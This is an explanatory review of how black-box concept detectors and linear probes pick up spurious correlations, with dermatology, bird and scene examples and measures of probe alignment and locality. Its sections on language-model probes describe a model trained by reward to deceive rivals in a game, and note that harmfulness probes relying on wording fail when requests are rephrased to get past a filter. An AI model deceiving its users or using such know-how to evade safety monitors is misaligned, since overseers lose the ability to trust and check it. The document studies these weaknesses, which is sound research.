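# Spurious correlations and bias in concepts defined by black-box models

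## What it means to define a concept by a black-box model

Concept-based explanation methods in machine learning describe an AI system's decision in words people already use. For example, an explanation might say that a bird belongs to one sparrow species rather than another because it has a striped chest, or that a skin growth is probably cancer because it is ulcerated. In many of these methods, a trained neural network determines when each word applies, so the word means whatever that network learned to detect. This is often close to what people mean by the word, but sometimes it is the background of the picture, a feature that often occurs with the real one, or a social stereotype.

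Suppose a dermatologist photographs a growth on a patient's cheek, and software labels it "likely malignant, ulcerated." The dermatologist knows what an ulcer is. *CBVLM* (2025), a method for classifying medical images with language models that also accept pictures, gives the usual definition as a break in the skin with loss of the epidermis and dermis, often sunken, with irregular borders. The software may contain no such description and instead define "ulcerated" entirely by a network that takes in pixels and returns a number, say 0.83, and an instruction to print the word when the number is high enough.

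The screen is imaginary, but scores of this kind exist. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, a public test of skin-lesion diagnosis from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, gives every image a score for "Ulceration, crust" and for six other groups of terms, including redness and pen ink. A model called MONET, which was trained on images and text from the medical literature, produced the scores. *PRISM* (Bouzon, da Rocha and colleagues, 2026) used MILK10k to test a diagnostic aid that shows a clinician how the diagnosis changes as each item of patient information is added. Including a concept score among those items would come close to the imaginary screen. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MILK10k's automated scores with dermatology datasets that experts annotated by hand. Such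 annotations take experts a lot of work, and only a small fraction of dermatology images have them.

### Concepts, detectors and predictors

A concept is a property that people can name and judge, and that an explanation uses to account for a model's output. Some concepts are defined by a rule. For example, *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a set of skin photographs labelled by dermatologists, defines a plaque as a raised lesion more than a centimetre across but less than a centimetre high, and a nodule as one at least a centimetre high. Anyone with a ruler can apply these definitions and check the result. For a black-box concept, an opaque trained model determines whether the concept is present. There is no such rule to consult, so one has to run the model and examine its outputs to find out what the concept covers.

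A concept detector, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and returns a list of scores, one for each concept: *g*(*x*) = (*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ). A task predictor, *h*, takes that list and returns the final answer, so the whole system computes *h*(*g*(*x*)). This notation comes from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, the input is a rapid stream of readings from a motion sensor, one of the concepts is "increased tremors", and the answer is a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. A neurologist can do little with the raw readings but can question whether the patient has increased tremors.

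If *h* takes only the concept scores as input, the system is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design, but researchers had already used it in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, before networks that predict the answer directly from pixels became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn such a network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept. They used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify species in bird photographs.

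*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) lists interpretability, predictability and intervenability as the aims of the design. The design appealed to users because it offered reasons they could read and correct.

The reasons are readable because *h* is often a linear formula, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. Daneshjou and colleagues built a model of this kind to separate malignant from benign lesions. Positive weights point towards malignant: "ulcer" has a weight of 1.190, "telangiectasia" (small visible blood vessels) has 1.022, and "patch" has −0.960. A dermatologist can read these weights and object to them, as Daneshjou and colleagues did with "scar". Its weight points towards benign, yet a skin cancer that returns will appear near the scar from its earlier removal.

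In an intervention, a user changes a concept score and the model recomputes its prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird whose striped chest the detector misses, and the task predictor picks the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, *h* runs again on the corrected list, and the model predicts the right species. Koh and colleagues note that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the bird or the patient. It also leaves *g* unchanged, so *g* may miss the stripes on the next bird too. An intervention makes sense only to the extent that the score and the user's word refer to the same thing.

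### Three ways for a network to define a word

The most direct way to define a concept by a black-box model is to train a detector on human concept labels. For SkinCon, two dermatologists drew up a list of 48 terms, and one dermatologist with six years' experience marked which of them applied to each image. The labeller needed no detailed explanation of the terms, since dermatologists learn them in their training. A network trained on this data gets only the images and a one or zero for each term, so it can learn any pattern in the pixels that reproduces those labels.

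How *g* and *h* learn also affects what the word ends up covering. Koh and colleagues compare training the two parts separately, one after the other, and jointly. Joint training minimises a sum,

task error + λ × concept error,

where λ sets how much the human labels count. When λ is small, a detector that departs from the dermatologist's marks costs little if the departure improves the diagnosis. The concept can then move towards whatever helps the final answer, and its score can carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage.

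A second way to define a concept starts from a network already trained for another purpose. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples. To define "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a random set of other pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's internal activations. That classifier is a concept probe, and the direction it finds is a concept activation vector. The example set can be small; Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30 pictures from a search engine. The skin model with the weight of 1.190 defines "ulcer" this way, as a direction inside a network for telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The direction was chosen because it separated 50 photographs with ulcers from 50 without.

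The third way needs no human to label any image. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together and can score how well a phrase fits a picture. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers get concept labels from a VLM. They can have the model turn the image and the phrase into vectors and use the closeness of the vectors as the score, or they can ask the model whether the concept is present. The resulting surrogate labels stand in for human ones, and developers often use them to train a new detector.

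Writing down a concept's definition does not settle what it means when a black-box model applies it. *CBVLM* includes definitions of ulcer, crust, plaque and other terms in its prompts, which is a sensible precaution, and readers can check those definitions. But the model still determines what in the image counts as a break in the skin, and how it does so is as opaque as it would be without the definition.

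### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a concept that helps prediction in the data but is not part of the concept's meaning. For example, crust on a lesion is dried fluid that, as *CBVLM* notes, often forms over an ulcer or wound. If most ulcers in a set of photographs have a crust and few other lesions do, a detector can score well on "ulcer" by finding crust.

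Crusts and ulcers are linked by ordinary biology, but the link is still spurious because a crust can occur without an ulcer, and a fresh ulcer may have no crust. Boostani, Zouboulis and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, recorded the two features separately for 290 basal cell carcinomas, the most common skin cancer. Of these, 64 had a crust and 42 had an ulcer, so at least 22 had a crust and no ulcer. MILK10k puts both findings under a single heading, so a high score doesn't indicate which of them the image shows.

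Where a correlation sits in the system affects whether a doctor can see it. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where knee arthritis is correlated with swelling but not caused by it. The task predictor may still use swelling, and often should, and a doctor can see the weight on "swelling" and judge whether it is reasonable. When *g* uses crust as a proxy for an ulcer, the doctor can't see the shortcut, because they can read only *g*'s output and what follows it.

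Testing the detector against human labels may not reveal the shortcut. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the validation data are skewed. For example, if crusts and ulcers occur together in the test photographs as they did in the training photographs, the crust detector passes the test despite relying on the shortcut.

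### Two meanings of "faithful"

People who work on explanations use the word "faithful" for two easily confused properties. An explanation is faithful to the model if it matches what the model computes. Kim and colleagues say that anyone explaining a finished network faces the challenge of making sure the explanation reflects the network's internals. Debole and colleagues worry instead that the concepts a model learns may not match the meaning people attach to them. In this second sense, a concept is faithful if its detector responds to what people mean by the concept's name on the data where the detector is used. The data matters because the same detector might respond to broken skin in hospital photographs and to glare in phone snapshots.

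Suppose the detector for "ulcer" learned to detect crust and gives the growth on the cheek a score of 0.9. The task predictor multiplies this by a weight of 1.2, which adds 1.08 to the case for malignancy, more than any other concept contributes. Setting the score to zero would flip the verdict. The explanation "malignant, mainly because ulcerated" therefore describes the model's arithmetic exactly, but it is wrong about the patient. The growth has a scab and no ulcer, as the dermatologist would find on looking closely.

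A CBM's design ensures the first kind of faithfulness for its second half, because *h* takes only the concept scores as input, but it does not ensure the second kind. Intervening on a concept score does not fully fix this. A dermatologist who spots the error can set "ulcer" to zero, but if *h* learned its weights from the detector's own scores, the weight of 1.2 reflects how well crust predicts cancer. There is no particular reason for that weight to also suit the dermatologist's correction, which is about ulcers.

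### Readable words, unreadable definitions

Debole and colleagues describe the standard CBM as a white-box inference layer on top of a black-box concept extractor. Users can read the list of concept names and their weights, but the definition of each concept stays inside the network. The skin model has 22 concepts, and a dermatologist could go through its weights in a few minutes. Going through *g* in the same way would mean reading a deep network, and the difficulty of doing that is why researchers turned to concepts in the first place. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that when CBMs are used to look for spurious correlations, those that the bottleneck layer itself learned in training remain hidden.

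Dermatologists' shared use of the word "ulcer" keeps its meaning stable, even though their concept, like a detector's, is not written down. SkinCon's labeller worked from training and habit, but when other dermatologists independently labelled a sample of the images, they agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. A dermatologist who calls a lesion ulcerated can also point to the spot, and a colleague who sees only crust there can disagree. A detector's score of 0.83 cannot be checked in these ways unless somebody finds out what the detector responds to.

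## Concept probes that detect what accompanies a concept

Linear concept probes are among the easier black-box detectors to investigate. The underlying network is opaque, but the probe is a single list of weights, and anyone with labelled examples can train a second probe and compare the two. Researchers who have done this find that a probe named after a concept often responds partly, and sometimes mostly, to things that tend to appear with the concept.

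### From example pictures to an importance score

Kim and colleagues obtain a CAV from a linear classifier that separates pictures of, say, striped things from random ones. The classifier works on the activations at one layer of the network, a long list of numbers *z* for each picture, and searches for a list of weights *v* and a constant *b* such that

*v*·*z* + *b* > 0 for pictures with the concept, and *v*·*z* + *b* < 0 for pictures without it.

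The product *v*·*z* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets, and *v* is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept. The CAV is *v* scaled to length one.

This procedure never specifies stripes, so the classifier can use any difference between the two sets of activations. There are usually many such differences, because a layer has far more activations than the analyst has pictures. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports that probes for all 148 concepts tested separated their training pictures perfectly. When many boundaries do this, the choice among them depends partly on the fitting software, and two common optimisers gave markedly different weights.

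TCAV, short for Testing with CAVs, is the method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure how much a concept matters to a class. Take a picture of a zebra, move its activations a tiny step in the direction *v*, and see whether the network's score for "zebra" rises or falls. The rate of change is a directional derivative,

*S* = ∇*s*(*z*)·*v*,

where *s* is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations and ∇*s* lists how fast it changes with each of them. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. If the zebra score rises in 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.8. Only the sign of *S* counts, so a minute effect in every picture would give a full 1.0.

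Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. The test removes meaningless directions, but it can't remove one that consistently represents the wrong thing, because every run uses the same example pictures with the same backgrounds. Kim and colleagues also sorted pictures by their similarity to a CAV and found a revealing case, in which the pictures of stripes closest to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes.

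### A boat detector that detects water

Suppose an analyst wants a probe for "boat" and has 100 pictures:

| | On water | Not on water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 45 | 5 |
| No boat | 5 | 45 |

If a detector that responds only to water correctly classifies 45 pictures with boats and 45 without, out of 100, it is 90% accurate on "boat". It is still wrong about every boat ashore and every stretch of empty water. An analyst who goes by accuracy would nevertheless choose it over a detector that responds to hulls but misses a few small, distant ones and scores 88%.

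The error then passes into the importance score. If *v* is really the direction for water, and the network's score for "pier" rises with water, TCAV will count boats as important to "pier" even if the network makes no use of boats.

As a boat detector, the water detector is wrong only on pictures of boats ashore and of water without boats, so its accuracy is one minus the share of such pictures. Like the crust detector, it passes a test on pictures from the same source. If half the pictures in a collection are exceptions of these two kinds, it does no better than chance.

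### Probes that never had an example of the concept

Real probes usually respond to both a concept and what accompanies it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues estimated how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy can be achieved without the concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. From Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have named and outlined the objects, they took 148 concepts. These were objects such as cars, dogs and buildings, each of which appears in at least 150 pictures and covers at least 1% of the image area. For each concept, they trained a standard probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, then tested it on 100 of each.

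They then ran the standard probe for a concept such as "horse" on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as horses. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives, labelled "horse", from the 50 ordinary pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. The direction this second probe finds is a false-positive CAV. Finally, they tested both probes on the same pictures, some of which did contain horses.

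Averaged over the 148 concepts, the standard probes were 81% accurate and the false-positive probes were 74% accurate. Guessing gives 50%, so probes given no examples of the concept achieved 24 of the standard probes' 31 points above chance. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", different objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

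The similarity figure probably overstates the case a little. The standard probe had already scored the false alarms highly, and both probes used the same 50 negative pictures, so some similarity follows from the design. A false alarm for "horse" could also be a cow, in which case the second probe may detect legs and a tail as well as pasture. The accuracy figure still seriously undermines the usual practice of validating a CAV by its probe's accuracy, because a probe could score in the seventies whether it detects the concept, its lookalikes or its surroundings.

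Images of what the probes respond to suggest that an object's surroundings play a large part. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and adjusts it until its activations match a given direction as closely as possible. For the standard "car" probe, the resulting image contained vegetation and road. Both became much fainter when they subtracted from the "car" direction the part it shared with its false-positive twin. The image for "boat" contained water, as in the toy example. Maps of where each probe found its evidence showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps detecting whether sky was there.

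### Three measures to set beside accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a CAV aligned to the extent that it captures the intended concept, and they propose three kinds of measurement.

Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the experimenter replaces the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that lack the concept. For example, a horse probe that relied on pasture should do much worse when the background is a kitchen.

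A linear probe's output is a sum over positions in the picture, so one can compute how much each region adds. The segmentation score is the fraction of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline, so it measures locality.

Augmentation robustness measures how much the probe's output moves when a change to the picture leaves the concept in place. If Δ*z* is the resulting change in activations, the score is

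*R* = 1 − the average of |*v*·Δ*z*| / ‖Δ*z*‖.

It equals 1 if the change never moves the activations along the CAV, and 0 if it moves them only along the CAV. The changes tested were mirroring the picture, removing its colour, adding noise and swapping the background.

They compared the standard classifier probe described above with four other types. A pattern probe takes the average activations for pictures with the concept and subtracts the average for pictures without it. A segmentation probe learns weights that make the map of contributions match the object's outline. A mixed probe averages the classifier and segmentation directions, and a joint probe trains on both objectives. Each of the five types also has a pooled version, which gives a feature the same weight wherever it occurs. In the table, the pooled version's result follows the slash. Each figure is a mean over five repeats,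 which is why the standard probe's accuracy differs slightly from the 81% above.

| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 / 84.8 | 55.1 / 57.1 | 16.1 / 18.6 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Pattern | 80.4 / 82.3 | 53.5 / 53.9 | 14.3 / 15.5 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 / 72.8 | 59.0 / 60.7 | 23.1 / 22.5 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
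| Mixed | 83.1 / 84.8 | 57.1 / 58.6 | 19.3 / 20.5 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
| Joint | 81.5 / 82.1 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 14.7 / 15.2 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

The standard probe's accuracy drops from 83% to 55% on new backgrounds, not far above guessing. Only about a sixth of its positive evidence lies on the object. Segmentation probes lose the least accuracy, but they start from a much lower level. The best hard accuracy in the table is only 61%. Some of the drop may come from the pasting itself, since a horse cut out and set in a kitchen is unlike anything ResNet50 trained on. Pooling improves nearly every measure. The robustness scores are less informative than they look, because almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are close to perpendicular, so a direction picked at random would also score near 1.

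Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the number of training pictures from 10 to 250 per side. Classifier and segmentation probes kept improving with more pictures, while pattern probes did well with few and then stopped gaining. Pattern probes rely on averages. If 99 of 100 boats are on water, the one ashore hardly changes the average, but a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it.

The experiment covers one network, mostly at one layer, and the main comparison uses 50 pictures per side. All the concepts are objects with an outline, so a concept like "ulcerated" might behave differently. There is also evidence that the CAVs do contain the concept, though they contain a good deal else. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across ResNet50's 1,000 classes, a step in the "dog" direction raised the score of dog breeds about 70% of the time, and that of most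 other classes about half the time. This held for every type of probe.

### The same model, explained with different pictures

The other features a CAV contains depend on the analyst's probe dataset, the labelled images used to explain a trained model. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the model and the explanation method fixed and changed only the probe dataset. The model was a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden.

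One method fits a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from human concept labels. With labels from ADE20k, the leading concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal and ice rink. With labels from Pascal, they were plaything and road, and "dog" was an important concept for cornfields. Another method, NetDissect, assigns concept names to individual neurons. The two datasets produced very different names for 60 of the 123 neurons compared. One neuron was labeled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

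CAVs also varied with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a CAV on each dataset for 32 concepts that were common enough in the combined data. The CAVs did well by the usual standard, yet the two for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". Such low similarity makes it hard to speak of a single direction for "rock" in a network. It doesn't prove that two CAVs would disagree about a given picture, since many directions can separate the same examples.

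Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset, and they advise choosing one that resembles the model's training data. This is hard because few datasets have concept labels. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, add that no method can confidently score the importance of a concept missing from the probe dataset. They propose attaching an error range to each concept's score. They also show, in a simplified mathematical setting with one relevant concept, that the chance of a standard estimator ranking that concept first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added.

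A skewed probe dataset can make a model appear to rely on a shortcut it never learned. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs and audited it with pictures into which they had inserted an artificial microscope-lens mark. The mark did not appear in the training photographs, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. In the audit pictures, however, the mark was correlated with melanoma, at levels from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts and classes. Scores based on CAVs stayed high and fluctuated.

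Their own method, ICON, gave the microscope mark less than 1% in the network's last two layers. It considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. When two concepts overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. In a simulation with known answers, the importance that linear probes gave to irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times as their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, while ICON's grew at most 1.2 times. ICON's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and its rule of favouring the stronger concept could understate a weaker one that the model uses. Whether or not ICON is the right fix, the problem with probing concepts one at a time remains, because the mark's true importance was zero by construction.

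### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the bathtub" suggests that the network detects the fixtures and infers the room from them. If so, the fixtures should be at least as easy to detect as the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this using normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a label above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the label is.

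The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they help explain. On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used for their bottleneck models, it was 2.3% for attributes such as wing colour and 65.9% for species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation all scored lower, ranging from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door", with "shower" at 18.8%. Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that scored lower than the scene itself.

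The comparison somewhat favors scenes, because the scene scores come from a network trained in full on scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on top of a network trained for something else. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a scene network. If the gap is real, probes may often infer the concept from the scene, while the explanation assumes that the scene is inferred from the concept. A probe for "bathtub" can do well by detecting bathrooms, and using its output to explain a "bathroom" prediction is then circular. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they describe as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

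### Probes for harmfulness in language models

Researchers also train linear probes on language models' activations to detect concepts such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. The feature that accompanies these concepts is usually the wording of the text.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested harmfulness probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe to separate ordinary instructions from a collection of malicious ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections. On two other collections of malicious requests, accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%, meaning the probes classified most of these requests as harmless.

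To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping their form. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to detect the style of the malicious collections. They also reacted to alarming words, misclassifying as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

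Some of the rewritten requests must have been strange, since the instructions to GPT-4o offered "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". But a much simpler test on the original collections supports the same conclusion. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences reached 84% to 100% accuracy on them, with no access to the model's activations. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three of the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on both harmless and malicious collections. These models could therefore recognize harmful requests, but the training data gave the probe an easier way to separate them from harmless ones.

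### Probes for truth

Truth probes have a similar weakness. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", at every layer of four models. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

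In a Llama model with 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. However, on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. A detector for "this city and this country belong together" would behave this way, because that property coincides with truth in plain statements but is the reverse of truth in negated ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained only on plain statements also handles negated ones well. The layer a probe is trained on therefore affects what it detects, even when accuracy on plain statements is nearly the same.

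How much could a probe have achieved from wording alone? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, answers this for several published probes by training classifiers on the text itself, using counts of short sequences of letters and words. The result is a floor, and a probe shows something about the model only to the extent that it rises above it. With a ceiling of 1, the share of the available room that a probe covers is

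(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A classifier that used only wording reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a high probe score there means very little. But the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 did much better than wording-only classifiers on harder tests. When trained on those number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the wording-only classifier scored 0.49, so the probes closed 94% of the gap between that classifier and perfect accuracy. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.50 for the wording-only classifier. Word counts alone cannot explain these results, which are among the better evidence that a probe can find something more general than its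 training examples.

Even then, the model's representation of truth may depend on familiar phrasing. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered text, so a drop in performance could not come from a mismatch between training and test wording. Across ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the text grew less like ordinary English. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements and fell from there, and the 70B version's fell more steeply. Negation was an exception, since a nonlinear probe retrained on negated statements did as well as before. This suggests that failures on negation, such as the one Poulis and colleagues found in early layers, come from how a probe was trained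 rather than from what the network contains.

Sometimes the training data make it impossible to tell which concept a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had language models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A "truth probe" and an "expected-answer probe" trained only on these conversations would therefore have identical labels and be the same probe.

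With rivals, the expected answer can differ from the truth. On a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs. Because the expected answer was always the opposite of the truth, the probe's AUROC for the expected answer must be 0.994. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly, although an observer who trusted the ally-trained probe's name might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, they may simply read a stored copy of it. Two other models in the game gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. On these, the ally-trained probes ranked the truth mostly correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Probes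 trained with the same labels therefore mostly followed the truth in two models and followed its opposite in another.

It is also unclear what "true" means for a system trained on human writing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 study of how truth probes generalise, says that they probably capture a blend of fact and widely accepted belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) suggests they may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. Plain statements about cities can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the true ones are also widely believed and likely to appear in print.

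### When a correlated probe is good enough

For sorting and counting, a probe that relies on a correlated feature can work well as long as the correlation holds. A harbour authority sorting its own camera footage may be well served by a boat detector that relies partly on water, because almost every boat its cameras record is afloat. If 1% of the pictures are exceptions, even a probe that detects only water is 99% accurate. Some evidence supports this defence of such probes. Jayabahu cites earlier deception probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, that reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from their training.

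Garg found that published probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations with a chatbot, while a classifier using only the text reached 92% to 98%. Either can be used to guess a user's age. However, the probes' accuracy does not show that the model has formed a representation of the user, because the people in these conversations were role-played and the scripts were written to reveal the attribute.

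Probes that detect what accompanies a concept are a much bigger problem in safety monitoring. People trying to get a harmful request past a filter will change its wording, which defeats a probe that depends on wording. A deception monitor has to work when the truth and the expected answer differ, but a probe trained only on examples where they agree has not been trained to tell them apart.

Explanations differ because they make a claim about the reason for an output. A water detector named "boat" gives the harbour authority the wrong reason for a correct count. Someone relying on the name would wrongly expect the system to notice a boat on a trailer.

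An analyst who relies on a correlation also needs to know that it holds where the probe will be used, and ordinary test sets provide weak evidence of this. In the toy collection, a boat detector and a water detector give different answers on only ten of the 100 pictures. To find out which one they have, the analyst needs many more labeled pictures of boats on land and of water without boats, drawn from the setting where the probe will be used.

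## Concept detectors that rely on the wrong part of the input

A concept probe can use only the features that a finished network contains, whereas the detector in a CBM trains on human concept labels from the start. The detector may still not learn the concept itself, because the labels usually don't show where in the photograph the concept is. It can therefore use any region that predicts the labels.

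### Saliency maps of single concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, checked which parts of the input trained concept detectors rely on. They used the two datasets from Koh and colleagues' original work: knee X-rays and CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. For the birds, they published saliency maps, which here colour each pixel by how much it matters to the score for one concept rather than for the species.

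They used three methods. The simplest, Gradients, measures how fast the concept score changes as each pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages that measurement over many noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image *b*, in this case random noise, and moves in small steps towards the photograph *x*. Pixel *i* then gets the value

(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × the average rate of change of the score with pixel *i* along the way.

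The highlighted pixels covered the whole bird for "wing pattern", and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The maps looked much the same whether the detector was trained jointly with the task predictor or independently. An independent detector never receives a training signal from the species task, so that signal can't fully explain these results.

These were a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. Saliency methods are also disputed more generally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, also fail a basic check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Local Additive Feature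 Attribution* (2026) describes the check as replacing the model's weights with random values and seeing whether the saliency map changes. If it doesn't, the map was not explaining the model. Even a method that passes may be uninformative.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested saliency methods on artificial logic problems, where the inputs needed for the answer are known. Every method missed some of the necessary information in some cases, so a map may leave out the relevant part of the input even when the detector uses it. They also warn of confirmation bias when people judge a map by whether it matches their expectations.

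Removing a body part from a picture tests whether a concept detector relies on that part. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a CUB bird photograph, and their detector still gave high scores to three concepts describing the bill. Two of the three scores stayed high after they removed the whole head. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) also removed a bird's head, and the score for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

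Huang and colleagues also drew a box around the peak of the saliency map for each concept tied to a body part, across the dataset, and checked whether the box contained the part's marked position. For standard CBMs built on eight different networks, the box contained it only 12% to 26% of the time, although the same models identified the species with 77% to 82% accuracy. These percentages depend on a saliency method, so they are weaker evidence than the removals, but they support the same conclusion.

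### Locality and three ways to measure it

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a computable definition of "the right part of the input". For concept *j* and input *x*, the local region *L*ⱼ(*x*) is a smallest set of features that fully determines whether the concept is present. For "red fruit", it would be only the fruit's pixels. A detector respects locality if changes outside *L*ⱼ(*x*) do not change its score for concept *j*.

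If every bird with a white chest also has a white tail, the chest pixels determine "white tail" as fully as the tail pixels do, so the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. In practice, Raman and colleagues take the region from human annotations of where each part or object is, which rely on the ordinary meaning of words like "tail".

They propose three measures, each based on a different kind of change to the input. In the formulas, *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the detector's score for concept *j*, between 0 and 1, and *k* is the number of concepts. The results are averaged over inputs.

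Locality leakage tests adversarial changes, chosen deliberately to mislead the detector:

(1/*k*) Σⱼ max |*g*ⱼ(*x*′) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)|, over every *x*′ identical to *x* inside *L*ⱼ(*x*).

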